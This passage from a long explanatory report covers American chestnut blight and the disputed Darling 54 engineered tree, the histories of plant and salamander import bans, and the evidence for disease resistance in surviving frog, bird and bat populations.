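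The claim that one eastern tree in four was a chestnut has a similar weakness. The USDA Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2022) reports that in the early 1900s chestnut made up more than a quarter of the timber cut in the southern Appalachians and almost half of that cut in Connecticut. But loggers sought out chestnut because its wood resists rot, so its share of the timber cut may have been higher than its share of the forest. Logging also favoured chestnut, because its cut stumps resprout quickly. In most areas, chestnut made up less than a quarter of the trees that early land surveyors recorded as markers of property corners.

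The modern figure of 431 million living stems is much better supported, because the Forest Service's national inventory measures trees in sample plots across the country. The sampling uncertainty is about 30 million either way. Roughly five in six of those stems are thinner than 2.5 centimetres. The ratio of 431 million to four billion, about a tenth, is therefore not a survival rate, because it compares mostly thin shoots with trees that once formed the forest canopy.

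A loss in the billions is credible, but the data do not show whether it was two billion or four.

### What the forest lost

A chestnut can seldom fertilise itself, so a shoot that survives long enough to flower usually needs another flowering chestnut nearby to produce nuts. Most such shoots have none, which is why the species can be functionally extinct even with hundreds of millions of living stems.

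Oaks and maples took over most of the space, along with hickories and other hardwoods. Heavy logging and fire suppression contributed to this change along with blight, and red maple benefits when fires become rare. The change in food for wildlife is easier to attribute to blight. Chestnuts produced a larger and steadier crop than oaks, hickories or beeches, according to the USDA's draft statement. Oaks produce few acorns in some years, so animals that had relied on chestnuts had little food in those autumns, even where oaks had replaced the chestnuts.

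Chestnut blight may have driven some insects extinct. In 1978 an entomologist listed seven moths thought to feed only on American chestnut, and presumed five of them extinct. If he was right, blight caused several global extinctions even though the chestnut itself survived. But many of these moths are tiny, with caterpillars that tunnel inside leaves or bark, and few people have searched for them. Living chestnut shoots still provide leaves, and some of the moths may also use chinquapins, smaller relatives of the chestnut. Collectors have since found at least one of the seven alive.

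Insects that need chestnut flowers or nuts should have been at greater risk than leaf-eaters, because shoots produce many leaves but rarely flower. Yet *Progress Report Spring 2026* (Newhouse, 2026) mentions that a rare chestnut bee has been found in SUNY ESF's research plots. Its survival is a reason to treat the moth extinctions as possible rather than established.

### A virus that weakens the fungus

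European chestnuts also caught blight, but many recovered. In the early 1950s the Italian plant pathologist Antonio Biraghi noticed cankers that were healing by themselves. The French researcher Jean Grente later isolated a pale, weak form of the fungus from such cankers and found that it could pass its weakness to deadly strains. The weakness is caused by a hypovirus, a virus that lives inside the fungus. An infected fungus grows more slowly, which gives the tree time to wall off the canker.

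The virus cannot survive outside fungal cells. It spreads when threads of two fungi touch and fuse, and it also gets into the spores that rain splashes. It does not enter the sexual spores that wind carries over longer distances, so new cankers often start without it.

Two fungi fuse successfully only if they match at several genes, which determine their compatibility type. If they don't match, the touching cells usually die, and the virus seldom spreads from one fungus to the other. Much of Europe has only a few compatibility types, while many North American forests have a large number. If all types are equally common, half of random meetings are between matching fungi in a forest with two types, compared with one in 20 in a forest with 20 types.

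The usual explanation for why the virus spread poorly in North America is probably incomplete. European chestnuts are somewhat more resistant than American chestnuts, so an infected tree lives longer and the virus has more time to reach it. An American chestnut shoot may die within a few years, and the virus can disappear with the fungus that carried it. The virus also slows its own spread by reducing the number of spores its host produces. In North America, treating individual cankers has often healed them without protecting the surrounding trees. But some chestnut stands in Michigan, outside the tree's natural range, have recovered with a naturally occurring hypovirus.

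Westbrook and colleagues report that at a site where hypoviruses keep blight mild, American chestnuts grew tallest and Chinese chestnuts shortest, with hybrids of about 75% American ancestry in between. Resistance may therefore come with slower growth. Where blight is severe, more resistant trees tend to grow taller, because blight slows the growth of the others. Breeders want a tree that has Chinese resistance but still grows like an American chestnut.

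### Hybrids and wild survivors

The traditional method of breeding blight-resistant chestnuts is backcrossing. Breeders cross a Chinese chestnut with an American one, select resistant offspring, and cross those with American trees again. After three backcrosses, the average tree is 15/16 American.

Backcrossing works well if resistance depends on two or three genes, because breeders can check for them in every generation. Without selection, any particular Chinese gene variant has only a one in eight chance of being passed down through three backcrosses, so if resistance depends on dozens of variants with small effects, most will be lost. Westbrook and colleagues found that resistance does depend on dozens of such variants. They compared DNA with canker severity in 3,365 trees and identified 17 markers linked to resistance, but together these explained only about a quarter of the inherited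 differences.

The team also compared hybrids with the offspring of large wild American chestnuts that had survived infection, and with an engineered line called Darling 54. They infected all the trees with virulent blight. They scored the resistance of the hybrids and the wild survivors' offspring on a scale where 0 is the average American chestnut and 100 is the average Chinese chestnut.

| Approach | Resistance | Main drawback |
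|---|---|---|
| Hybrids with Chinese chestnut | Breeding population averages 22; four of the best families scored 56–85 | More American ancestry usually means less resistance |
| Offspring of wild survivors | First generation averaged 8.5; one second-generation family scored 98 | Only 7 of 143 purely American trees scored above 50 |
| Darling 54 | Cankers 38% shorter than on siblings without the added gene | Trees grew 22% more slowly than those siblings |

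The four hybrid families had only 64% to 68% American ancestry. The wild survivors' family that scored 98 is remarkable because its trees have no Chinese ancestry, but the trial was small and used seedlings. It is not yet known whether they will resist blight as adults.

Genomic selection should speed up the breeding of hybrids. Researchers start with trees whose DNA and canker scores they know, and estimate how much each of thousands of DNA markers adds to resistance. They can then predict a seedling's resistance from a leaf sample instead of waiting years to infect it. Predicted and actual resistance had a correlation of about 0.61. The predictions were 20% better than those from family records, but less accurate than infecting the trees. The Foundation therefore plans to use DNA to choose which seedlings to plant, and field tests to choose which of those become parents.

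In computer simulations, selecting the best fifth of the next generation raised average resistance from 22 to between 65 and 68 and increased height by 15% to 17%. Jared Westbrook, the Foundation's director of science, gave the University of Maryland a more cautious forecast of roughly twice the current resistance, or about 44, with about 75% American ancestry. The team expects to have large quantities of seed for restoration trials within 7 to 15 years, but learning how the trees perform in forests will take longer.

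### The wheat gene in Darling 54

Scientists at SUNY ESF took a different approach, giving an American chestnut a wheat gene for oxalate oxidase (OxO), an enzyme that breaks down the fungus's oxalic acid. The enzyme does not kill the fungus, which in principle can live in the bark without killing the tree. This is therefore closer to tolerance than resistance, and the trees could still infect their neighbours.

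A tree that carries one copy of the gene passes it to about half its offspring, so researchers can compare siblings with and without it. This largely removes differences in parentage and growing conditions. The 38% and 22% in the table come from comparing 259 trees with the gene to 217 without it. These are the most useful figures in the dispute over Darling 54 because scientists from both the Foundation and SUNY ESF co-wrote the paper.

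SUNY ESF's *ESF Darling Chestnut Science Summary* (2023) reports a larger difference for four-year-old trees. Three months after infection, cankers on trees without the gene were more than three times as large as those on trees with it. If "large" refers to area, the two results are close, because a canker with three times the area is about 1.7 times as long.

Smaller cankers may still kill a tree if they keep growing. Westbrook and colleagues found that they did so in 13% of the trees that had looked most resistant after a year. The American Chestnut Foundation's *Darling 58 Performance* reports the same problem in Indiana and suggests that the trees may gradually switch the gene off, or that breaking down oxalic acid may not be enough to stop blight.

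The evidence on growth is more mixed. At SUNY ESF, three-year-old trees with the gene averaged about 75 centimetres, against 95 for siblings without it. In an early trial across three states, they averaged 43 centimetres, against 65 for their siblings. Newhouse, who directs the SUNY ESF project, says the difference disappears on some sites, including wooded ones where people might plant chestnuts. The Foundation's worst result comes from a plot in Virginia, where 5 of 24 trees with the gene survived to age five, compared with 19 of 24 siblings. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, but this was one plot, and SUNY ESF reports excellent survival in its own mixed planting.

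Only 4% of the trees with one copy of the gene combined high resistance with near-normal height. Breeders could select those few, as they do with hybrids, but the average Darling 54 tree is at a serious disadvantage in a forest, where it must compete with other saplings for light.

### The wrong tree

Until late 2023, everyone involved thought these trees were Darling 58. SUNY ESF had created several lines at the same time, each with the wheat gene at a different place in the genome, and had chosen Darling 58 for development. Researchers in Maine then found the gene on chromosome 4. In Darling 58 it is on chromosome 7, so the trees belonged to another line, Darling 54. A SUNY ESF scientist told the Press Herald that someone must have swapped two labels in or around 2016.

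The mistake mattered because in Darling 54 the wheat gene landed inside a chestnut gene called SAL1 and deleted 1,069 DNA letters from it. SAL1 helps regulate growth and the response to stress in other plants, and the chestnut has no second copy elsewhere in its genome. When breeders cross two Darling 54 trees, a quarter of the offspring should inherit the insertion from both parents, but Westbrook and colleagues found only 8 in 99. The Foundation calls this double inheritance "largely lethal", which fairly describes the missing seedlings, although Newhouse reports that some survivors have grown well and flowered.

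Every tree that inherits the wheat gene also inherits the damaged SAL1, so comparing siblings cannot show which of the two slows growth. SUNY ESF's next line, DarWin, makes more of the enzyme when the tree is wounded or infected. The first few DarWin trees seem to grow normally, but DarWin differs from Darling 54 in both the gene's location and its activity, so their growth cannot identify the cause either. Real Darling 58 trees would help, but the Foundation says only a handful exist, and perhaps just one.

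The American Chestnut Foundation ended its support for Darling 58 in December 2023. *TACF Discontinues Development of Darling 58* (2023) cites poor field results and the deletion. The Foundation had given the project more than $2 million over 11 years, plus legal and scientific help that it values at about the same amount. It also objected to SUNY ESF's plan to license the trees to a for-profit company, American Castanea (now SilvaBio), because it feared that the price of seedlings would slow restoration. The Foundation's chief conservation officer, Sara Fern Fitzsimmons, complained that it had learned of the mix-up from the Maine researchers and not from SUNY ESF.

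The Foundation runs a rival breeding programme and SUNY ESF has a product awaiting approval, so each has an interest in the outcome. SUNY ESF (2024) maintained that Darling was "suitable for release and further study" and had no major performance problems, but the jointly published growth figures make the claim about performance hard to accept.

### Deregulation and the argument over release

SUNY ESF submitted a corrected petition in August 2024. On 27 August 2026 the USDA announced that it would no longer regulate Darling 54, effective the next day. USDA APHIS's *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (2026) explains that the tree is unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than an ordinary American chestnut. A tree could pass this narrow test and still be useless for restoring the species. Even the Foundation had said, when it withdrew, that the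 trees' pest risk was no different.

Darling 54 still needs approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates as pesticides the substances that plants produce to protect themselves. Newhouse says the agency has never reviewed a wild tree before. American Chestnut Restoration's *USDA Deregulates Darling 54 After Six-Year Federal Review* (2026), a press release by a group that supports the tree, quotes the EPA as finding no "significant environmental concerns" when it commented on the USDA's review. That comment is not an approval, and the EPA had not announced a decision by early October 2026. Consultation with the Food and Drug Administration on the safety of the nuts is voluntary. DarWin will need its own review.

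Supporters argue that a century of breeding has not returned the tree to the forest and that Darling 54 is good enough to start with. In SUNY ESF's *USDA Approval Advances Efforts to Restore the American Chestnut* (2026), Newhouse says the trees tolerate blight better than any other fully American chestnuts his team has tested. The gene can also be crossed into wild trees from across the range, which would preserve their local adaptations. SilvaBio's *USDA Deregulates The Darling 54 American Chestnut* (2026) describes going from thousands of trees to millions.

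Opponents think the release may be impossible to reverse. The Canadian Biotechnology Action Network's *Comments to the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA-APHIS)* (2025) argues that a label error that went unnoticed for years shows how little anyone understood the tree, and that the USDA did not properly assess effects over the centuries a chestnut can live. Canada lists the American chestnut as endangered. The Canadian Biotechnology Action Network (2026) reports that the volunteers who breed it there fear that pollen or seed from Darling 54 will mix with the wild population. *USDA Approves Defective GMO Tree for Release into Wild Forests* (Taylor, Petermann and Lee, 2026) claims that the decision threatens the survival of millions of wild chestnuts.

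That last claim is weak, since blight already kills nearly all wild chestnuts before they reproduce. Rapid natural spread is also unlikely. In its draft statement, the USDA puts the range of effective pollination at no more than 400 metres and estimates that chestnuts might need centuries to become common again without a major planting effort. But SilvaBio intends to make such an effort. Slow natural spread reassures the USDA, but it would also delay any benefit to the forest.

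The Foundation's objection is more persuasive. Slow-growing trees with a damaged gene, if planted in large numbers, could pass both traits to the better chestnuts that breeders hope to plant later. Keeping Darling 54 in monitored plots until the trees have competed in a forest for a decade or two would reduce that risk. Darling 54 is also susceptible to ink disease, so in much of the southeast it would need further breeding even if it tolerated blight perfectly. Some hybrids already have partial resistance to both diseases.

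## Trade records and import bans: plants, timber and salamanders

When blight reached the United States on Asian chestnuts in the late 1800s, no federal law allowed officials to stop the shipment. Governments now inspect imported plants and require exporters to treat wooden crates. A few have restricted the salamander trade before the fungus Bsal had reached them.

### Reconstructing a route

Customs records don't list fungi that nobody has detected, so researchers combine several incomplete sources to trace how a disease spread. Shipping data show which plants or animals moved between two countries, and when. Interception records list the pests that inspectors found in particular cargoes. First-detection dates show where a disease appeared earliest. If a disease first appears around nurseries that import a host plant, and inspectors have found the pathogen on that plant, the plant trade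 is the likely route.

All these records can mislead. A disease can spread for years before anyone notices it, as chestnut blight probably did, so it may have arrived somewhere other than where it was first detected. Interception records contain only what inspectors looked for and could see. Shipping data can be too vague to help. For example, Bay Nature's *Deadly Fungus Found in California Salamanders* (2022) reports that some salamanders enter the United States in packages marked only "amphibian". For many older invasions, researchers have inferred the route from the pathogen's biology, without any record of the shipment.

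### Nursery plants and logs

White pine blister rust has one of the best-documented routes. The fungus alternates between white pines and currant or gooseberry bushes. German and French nurseries raised American white pines for export, and the seedlings caught the rust there. Botanists first reported it in North America in 1906, on currant leaves in Geneva, New York. In 1909 a plant pathologist found infected seedlings in shipments that one German nursery had sent to 226 places in the Midwest. Infected seedlings from France reached the Vancouver area in 1910, and the rust later killed up to 90% of the western white pines in some forests. European pathologists had warned that this might happen.

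The fungus-like organism *Phytophthora ramorum* causes sudden oak death and also infects the leaves of many garden shrubs. It began killing oaks and tanoaks in California in the mid-1990s and appeared in European nurseries at about the same time. Genetic studies indicate that the two populations had separate origins, and that the Californian outbreak probably started in nurseries. Rain and streams then spread the organism locally, and nursery plants carried it over long distances.

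Dutch elm disease travelled in timber. Bark beetles carry the fungus from elm to elm and breed under the bark, so an unpeeled log can contain both the beetles and the fungus. The disease reached the United States by 1930 in European logs imported for veneer. A more aggressive form reached Britain in the 1960s. Researchers later found this form and its beetles together in elm logs arriving from Canada, which was unusually direct evidence of spread through trade.

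Ash dieback, a fungal disease from East Asia, reached Britain by more than one route. It had been killing ash trees in Poland since the early 1990s. For years scientists attributed it to a fungus native to Britain, which undermined the case for an import ban. In early 2012 inspectors found the disease on nursery saplings from the Netherlands, and the government banned ash imports that October. By then the disease was also in East Anglian woods, some of them far from any recent planting, where spores had probably blown across the North Sea. An earlier ban would have kept out the infected saplings, but not spores carried by the wind.

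None of these diseases has yet made a tree species extinct, but people moving living plants or fresh wood brought each one to trees that had never been exposed to it.

About 69% of the 82 most damaging introduced forest pests in the United States probably arrived on live plants. But 65 of the 82 are insects. Of the 17 diseases, 47% probably came on live plants and 19% with wood, and the rest by other or unknown routes. The 69% figure therefore overstates the share of tree diseases linked to live plants.

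*Biogeographical patterns and determinants of invasion by forest pathogens in Europe* (2013) reports an exponential increase in invasive forest pathogens in recent decades. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since DNA tests now distinguish fungi that could not previously be told apart. The study concludes that eradication seems impossible and that prevention, though difficult, is the only reliable measure.

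### What inspectors miss

A plant can carry a fungus for months without symptoms, and growers often ship dormant plants, on which leaf diseases are invisible. Between 2003 and 2010, US inspectors found pests in 22,267 plant shipments, or 2.6% of those that arrived. They recorded insects in 18,008 of these shipments and diseases in only 2,773.

The US Department of Agriculture has measured how many infested plant shipments its inspectors miss. In 2009, they found pests in 3.3% of 24,781 shipments of 24 common plant genera during ordinary checks. When the same inspectors examined a random sample of 996 shipments much more thoroughly, they found pests in 11.9%. Ordinary inspection therefore missed about 72% of the shipments with visible pests. The true miss rate must be higher because even a thorough inspection cannot reveal an infection without symptoms.

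More inspectors would help only up to a point. In 2010 there were about 65, each responsible for about 43 million plants a year.

### Plant quarantine and treated wood

Blister rust helped persuade Congress to pass the Plant Quarantine Act of 1912, which gave the federal government power to restrict plant imports. Quarantine Number 1 banned imports of white pines and their close relatives. By then the rust was established in eastern and western North America, so the ban could at best prevent further introductions.

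A broader rule, Quarantine 37, followed in 1918. The officials who wrote it expected small, infrequent shipments of fewer than 100 plants, which growers would use as breeding stock, and they expected fumigation to kill any insects. In 2007, imports reached 3.15 billion plants, some shipments contained hundreds of thousands of plants, and fumigation was no longer required for every shipment.

It is hard to tell whether the quarantines reduced arrivals. New forest pests have become established in the United States at a fairly steady rate since 1860, even though plant imports rose more than sixfold between the late 1960s and 2007. If each imported plant had remained equally risky, the rate should have risen too. The rules may have made each plant safer. But the pests that travel most easily may also have arrived first, leaving fewer to come, and some recent arrivals are probably still undiscovered.

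The evidence on wood packaging is better. An international standard adopted in 2002 requires exporters to heat the wood in crates and pallets to 56 °C for 30 minutes, or to fumigate it. US port records from 2003 to 2009 suggest that the share of infested packaging fell by 36% to 52% after the United States adopted the standard. This reduction is useful but leaves much of the risk in place, and its statistical significance depended on which starting point the researchers chose. The standard mainly targets insects, so it should reduce the risk from beetle-borne diseases more than from fungi that travel on living leaves.

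Quarantine after arrival gives hidden infections time to become visible. New Zealand requires it for all imported whole plants and cuttings, while the United States requires it only for certain groups, such as grapevines and fruit trees. Holding every imported plant would be expensive, and officials would still have to recognise the disease when it appeared.

Most American plant rules also depend on a list of known dangers. Chestnut blight might not have been on such a list, because it does little harm to chestnuts in East Asia. In 2011 the Department of Agriculture created a category of plants that importers cannot bring in until the department has assessed their risk. This lets officials act sooner, but they still need some reason to suspect a plant.

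### Restricting salamanders before Bsal arrives

North American governments had unusually early warning of Bsal, because researchers identified it in Europe before anyone had found it in North America. The United States has 221 native salamander species, more than any other country, according to The Wildlife Society's *Can pet trade help prevent amphibian disease*. Infection trials had shown that Bsal kills some of these species, and nobody had a practical way to treat wild populations.

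The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service used the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900, to ban imports of 20 salamander genera containing 201 species from 28 January 2016. It skipped the usual public comment on a proposed rule so that the fungus would not arrive in the meantime. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) reports that the agency decided against inspecting imports instead because carriers are hard to tell from healthy animals. People who break the rule risk fines and up to six months in prison.

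The agency listed a whole genus if tests showed that at least one of its species could carry Bsal and there was no conclusive evidence that others could not. It did not list untested genera. One scientific reviewer objected that traders might switch to the unlisted genera. The reviewer also noted that a ban on all salamanders would cost an estimated $4 million, compared with $3.8 million for the partial ban. The agency replied that it could not list a genus without evidence.

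The reviewer's concern was justified. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Injurious Wildlife Species; Listing Salamanders Due to Risk of Salamander Chytrid Fungus* (2025) made the first ban final and added 16 genera that later research had shown to be carriers. One of them, the Chinese newt genus *Pachytriton*, had stayed off the list for nine years, although it was among the four most commonly imported genera between 2004 and 2014.

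The 2025 rule covers live and dead animals, hybrids and body parts. It exempts eggs, as well as specimens treated with heat or chemicals that would kill the fungus. Zoos, schools, doctors and scientists can apply for permits, and federal agencies can import animals for their own use without a permit. A September 2025 bulletin from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Ban on Importation and Interstate Transport of 36 Genera of Salamanders*, shows that the list still had 36 genera.

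The bulletin's title overstates the restriction on transport. In 2017 the United States Association of Reptile Keepers won an appeal when the court held that the law does not forbid moving listed animals between the 49 continental states. Owners can therefore still trade salamanders that were already in the country, and their offspring, across most state borders.

Switzerland banned imports of salamanders and newts in 2015. Canada did the same in 2017, with exceptions by permit, so it did not have to decide which genera were dangerous. The European Union already had outbreaks in the wild. MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site, reports that the European Food Safety Authority also found evidence of Bsal in captive salamanders in five countries and suggested banning or restricting imports. In 2018 the EU chose restrictions that require traders to quarantine salamanders and have them tested or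 treated. These rules keep the trade legal but do not address infected animals already in private collections.

### Ten years of looking for Bsal

Waddle, Grear and colleagues (2020), in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, found the fungus in none of the 11,189 samples they collected from wild amphibians. They sampled 594 sites in 35 US states and one site in Mexico, choosing places and species at high risk.

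That makes a widespread infection very unlikely, but it cannot exclude a small one. Surveyors took an average of about 19 samples per site. At Bunderbos in 2018, years after the Dutch outbreak, one salamander in 61 carried Bsal. At that rate, 19 samples would miss the fungus about 73% of the time. A new outbreak would be easier to detect because more animals would be infected, but only if someone sampled the affected pond. USGS's *Preventive actions in response to the Bsal threat reduced Bsal risk* adds that a survey reduces the risk only for the period it covers, because an infected animal could arrive the following week.

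Later searches have also found no Bsal. Students at North American colleges now swab amphibians as part of a network, which the Amphibian Disease Portal describes in *SNAPS*. Anonymous testing of US pet businesses found Bd and ranavirus but no Bsal. In *No detection of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans after non-native salamander putative pet release*, Edwards, Grant and colleagues (2026) found no Bsal after someone apparently released a pet newt in Massachusetts. The animal was an Iberian ribbed newt, whose genus had been on the import list since 2016.

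Frogs are a larger gap in the American ban. The agency left them out in 2016 because none had caught Bsal in early trials, but later work showed that some can catch it. The Association of Fish and Wildlife Agencies notes that fire-bellied toads, which can be infected, remain in trade. The United States still imports about four million amphibians a year, according to National Geographic's *How a deadly fungus could decimate North America’s salamanders*.

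Smuggled animals also get past import bans. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tahoe City Resident Pleads Guilty* describes a man who shipped banned species into the country and had 81 live newts at home. Some of the seized newts carried Bd.

In November 2025 an unrecognised disease appeared in a private American collection of *Salamandra*, the genus that includes the fire salamander. PARC's *Pathogen Alert* (2026), a notice from a network of amphibian and reptile conservationists, reports that tests ruled out Bsal, Bd and ranavirus. Between 35% and 55% of the salamanders in affected collections died. In early laboratory trials, two native species also fell ill after contact with contaminated soil and water. Scientists suspected that the pathogen came from another continent, but by February 2026 they had not identified it.

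Importing *Salamandra* had been illegal for almost ten years by then. The animals could have been legal descendants of earlier imports, or smuggled animals could have brought in the pathogen. KIRO 7's *16 invasive newts with ‘potentially deadly pathogen’ seized in Whatcom County* reports that a Boston dealer had obtained banned newts in Europe and held 300 to 500 amphibians and reptiles exposed to a dangerous pathogen. The timing suggests, but does not establish, a connection with the *Salamandra* outbreak.

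### The pet trade's objections

The Pet Industry Joint Advisory Council, a US trade association, told Bay Nature that it supports moratoria "only until a clean trade can be established". It argues that permanent bans discourage businesses from investing in ways to prevent and treat disease.

The Lacey Act rules already allow imports of salmon and trout certified free of certain pathogens. A similar system for salamanders is conceivable, because laboratories can test skin swabs for Bsal and warmth can cure some infected animals, though some salamanders cannot tolerate the heat. The Fish and Wildlife Service objected that laboratories had not standardised the tests, that treatment might not work on a large scale and that someone would have to enforce the requirements.

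The industry might solve these practical problems, so the case for making the ban permanent is weaker than the case for imposing it quickly. But certificates cover only diseases someone has thought to test for, and the sick *Salamandra* of 2025 would have passed tests for Bsal, Bd and ranavirus.

The strongest argument for acting before detection is that the government can lift an unnecessary ban, but nobody knows how to remove Bsal once it is established in the Appalachians. By the time the first infected wild salamander is found, prevention will have failed. If the ban proves unnecessary, traders will have lost some years of sales.

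### Crediting a ban for an outbreak that did not happen

The United States has recorded no Bsal in the ten years since the first ban, but it had recorded none before the ban either, despite years of imports from genera now known to carry it. If the fungus had a 5% chance of becoming established each year without a ban, there would still be a 60% chance of ten years without it. If the ban removed nine-tenths of that annual risk, the chance would be 95%. Ten years without Bsal would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely with a very effective ban as with a useless one.

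Changes in trade are better evidence. *Evaluation of regulatory action and surveillance as preventive risk-mitigation* (Grear, Mosher and colleagues, 2021) found that imports of the listed salamanders fell after 2016. It concluded that the ban had reduced the risk, but by less than it could have, because the list left out species that can carry Bsal. This conclusion comes from a risk model, not a count of prevented outbreaks.

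Officials could learn more by testing the animals they seize and a random sample of those that enter legally. If seized salamanders sometimes carried Bsal while legal imports did not, the ban would be keeping out infected animals. If infected frogs were arriving legally, a ban limited to salamanders would still let the fungus in.

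## Recovery and evolved resistance in surviving populations

Once a pathogen such as Bd is established in the wild, people can rarely remove it, so the remaining animals have to live with it. Some populations have begun to grow again while the pathogen is still present. They may have evolved resistance, but a population can also recover without any inherited change.

### Recovery without evolution

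After a die-off the survivors are scarce, so each meets fewer infected animals. This may not help much against Bd. *Significant reductions of host abundance weakly impact infection intensity of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* reports that removing animals from a wild population made infections only slightly lighter.

The survivors may also live in places poorly suited to the pathogen. *The effect of salt dosing for chytrid mitigation on tadpoles* notes that frogs have persisted or recovered in small pockets where the water is warmer, saltier or more alkaline than is usual for Bd.

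Immigration can hide continuing deaths. If half the frogs in a pond survive each year and 30 arrive from elsewhere, the population levels off at about 60, even if none of the pond's own young reach adulthood. Successful breeding can also make up for heavy losses. If disease cuts annual adult survival from 80% to 40%, numbers stay steady as long as each adult adds an average of 0.6 new adults a year, rather than the 0.2 needed before.

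In all these cases the animals are as vulnerable as before. If the neighbouring ponds lose their frogs or a few breeding seasons fail, the population may collapse again.

### What would show inherited resistance

A lethal disease can select for resistance very quickly. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 frogs carry a gene variant that raises their chance of surviving an outbreak from 5% to 50%. About 10 carriers and 49 other frogs survive, so the share of carriers rises from 2% to 17% in one season. But only 59 frogs are left, and they may die out before they can multiply. If 2% of frogs carry the variant, a population of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no carriers.

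To show that this has happened, researchers have to exclude several other explanations.

| Other explanation | Test that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| The pathogen has become milder | Infect similar animals with old and new samples of it |
| The site protects the animals | Infect animals from surviving and never-exposed populations under the same conditions |
| The animals acquired immunity during their lives | Use young raised from eggs without exposure |
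| The population was always more resistant | Compare it with samples taken before the outbreak |

To tell resistance from tolerance, they also have to measure both how heavily the animals are infected and how ill they become.

### Frogs that returned in Panama

Voyles, Woodhams and colleagues (*Shifts in disease dynamics in a tropical amphibian assemblage*, 2018) returned to El Copé and two other Panamanian sites where Bd had struck between 2004 and 2007. They followed 12 streamside species that had become extremely rare or seemed to have vanished. Nine, including the harlequin frog *Atelopus varius*, were recovering in the sense that surveyors were finding them again, which is weaker evidence than rising population counts. A smaller share of the frogs carried Bd than during the outbreaks.

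The researchers compared frozen Bd samples from 2004 with samples from 2012–2013. The old and new samples grew equally fast, released similar numbers of zoospores and suppressed frog immune cells equally well. When the team infected each *A. varius* frog with one of three old or three new samples, every frog died within 48 days. The old and new Bd genomes did not differ consistently either. This is strong evidence that a milder fungus does not explain the frogs' return.

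The evidence that the frogs had changed is weaker. Many frogs release skin secretions that slow the growth of Bd. Across six species, secretions collected after the outbreaks inhibited the fungus better than those collected before, but the two sets came from different places. Secretions from wild *A. varius* also worked better than those from a captive colony founded with frogs collected before Bd arrived. That comparison used very few frogs, and captivity itself could have weakened the secretions. Nobody raised young from the surviving populations and infected them, so the study doesn't show that better defences are inherited.

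Some frogs may have recolonised the sites from the lowlands. Voyles and colleagues thought this unlikely for species that live only in the mountains, and knew of no evidence that lowland frogs were more resistant. The survivors may also be exposed to less of the fungus. At El Copé, *A. varius* had been very common and heavily infected, so its collapse removed a major source of zoospores.

The recovering species made up only about 20% of those that had declined at El Copé. Some of the species that declined may not be able to develop better skin defences. *When Defenses Fail* reports that secretions from captive-bred Panamanian golden frogs, close relatives of *A. varius*, increased the growth of Bd. Conservationists are releasing captive-bred *A. varius*, but Roberto Ibáñez, one of the researchers, warns in *What stops mass extinctions?* (2018) that these frogs may have weaker defences than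 wild survivors.

### Yellow-legged frogs moved to empty lakes

In 2016, Roland Knapp and his colleagues reported that some populations of the Sierra Nevada yellow-legged frog in Yosemite National Park had survived Bd and later grown to hundreds of adults. In laboratory trials, frogs from recovering populations developed lighter infections than frogs from populations that had never been exposed to the fungus. Because the trials kept both groups in the same conditions, the difference came from the frogs rather than their lakes.

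In *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery*, Knapp, Wilber and colleagues (2024) tested whether resistant frogs could restore lost populations. Between 2006 and 2020 they made 24 transfers from three recovering populations to 12 sites without frogs, usually moving about 30 adults at a time. They tagged each frog and returned for up to 16 years to see which were still alive.

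The frogs bred and their young reached adulthood at nine of the 12 sites. Every earlier attempt with frogs from populations never exposed to Bd had failed because the frogs developed heavy infections and died. The transferred frogs carried about as much Bd after the move as before, although frog density at their new sites was only a tenth to a hundredth of that at their original sites. Low density therefore doesn't explain why their infections stayed light.

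Resistance alone did not ensure that relocated frogs survived. Of the seven populations started after 2013, five had first-year survival of at least 50%, compared with one of the five started earlier. Knapp and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to choosing better sites, especially ones with submerged boulders and overhanging banks where frogs can spend the winter. Winter weather, altitude and source population helped to predict survival, but the amount of Bd on a frog when it was moved did not.

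The researchers also projected each population 50 years ahead, assuming a single release of 40 adults. Six populations had annual adult survival above 50%. Their predicted growth ranged from 7% to 28% a year, which would double their numbers in about ten years at the lowest rate and three at the highest. Each had a less than 50% chance of extinction if more than 10% of young frogs survived their first year after leaving the tadpole stage. The researchers call these risks low, although a risk just under 50% would not be low. The other six populations were more likely than not to die out at every survival rate the researchers assumed for young frogs.

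The frogs' resistance is well established, but it is unclear how it arose. The transferred adults had grown up with Bd and could have acquired immunity. At three sites, adults born after the transfer survived at least as well as the original ones, as expected if resistance were inherited, but they had also grown up with Bd. The source populations may also have been more resistant before the fungus arrived. Knapp and colleagues are now releasing frogs from several sources at the same site and using genetic tests to see which leave the most descendants. This should show whether inherited differences help some populations do better, but not when those differences arose.

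Even in growing populations, Bd still kills many young frogs just after they change from tadpoles.

Success with this species doesn't mean similar transfers will work for its relatives. Adams, Pessier and colleagues (2020), in *Chytridiomycosis-induced mortality in a threatened anuran*, examined two possible sources of California red-legged frogs for release in Yosemite. At one, young frogs carried lethal amounts of Bd.

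### Tolerant birds and surviving bat colonies

The Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi provides better evidence of tolerance. On the island of Hawaiʻi, this honeycreeper has become common again in some lowland forests where malaria is always present. Atkinson and colleagues (2013) infected lowland and highland ʻamakihi in captivity. Both groups carried similar numbers of parasites, but the lowland birds lost less weight and fewer died.

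Because birds that survive malaria stay infectious, a growing ʻamakihi population can help sustain the disease that kills ʻiʻiwi. ʻIʻiwi may not evolve the ʻamakihi's tolerance, because far fewer of them survive their first infection.

In bats, it is harder to separate the effects of the animal's traits from those of its surroundings. A little brown bat may survive white-nose syndrome because it resists the fungus or because its cave is too cold or dry for the fungus to grow quickly. Grimaudo and colleagues (2022) moved bats between hibernation sites and found that survival depended on both the bats' traits and the conditions in the cave. A surviving colony may therefore survive less well in a warmer cave.

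### Rediscovered harlequin frogs

Some harlequin frog species thought to be extinct have been found again. *Harlequin frog rediscoveries provide insights into species persistence* (Jaynes et al., 2022) reports that 18 to 32 species were rediscovered over two decades, or 25% to 37% of the possible extinctions in the group. Jaynes told MSUToday that 87 species had been missing in total.

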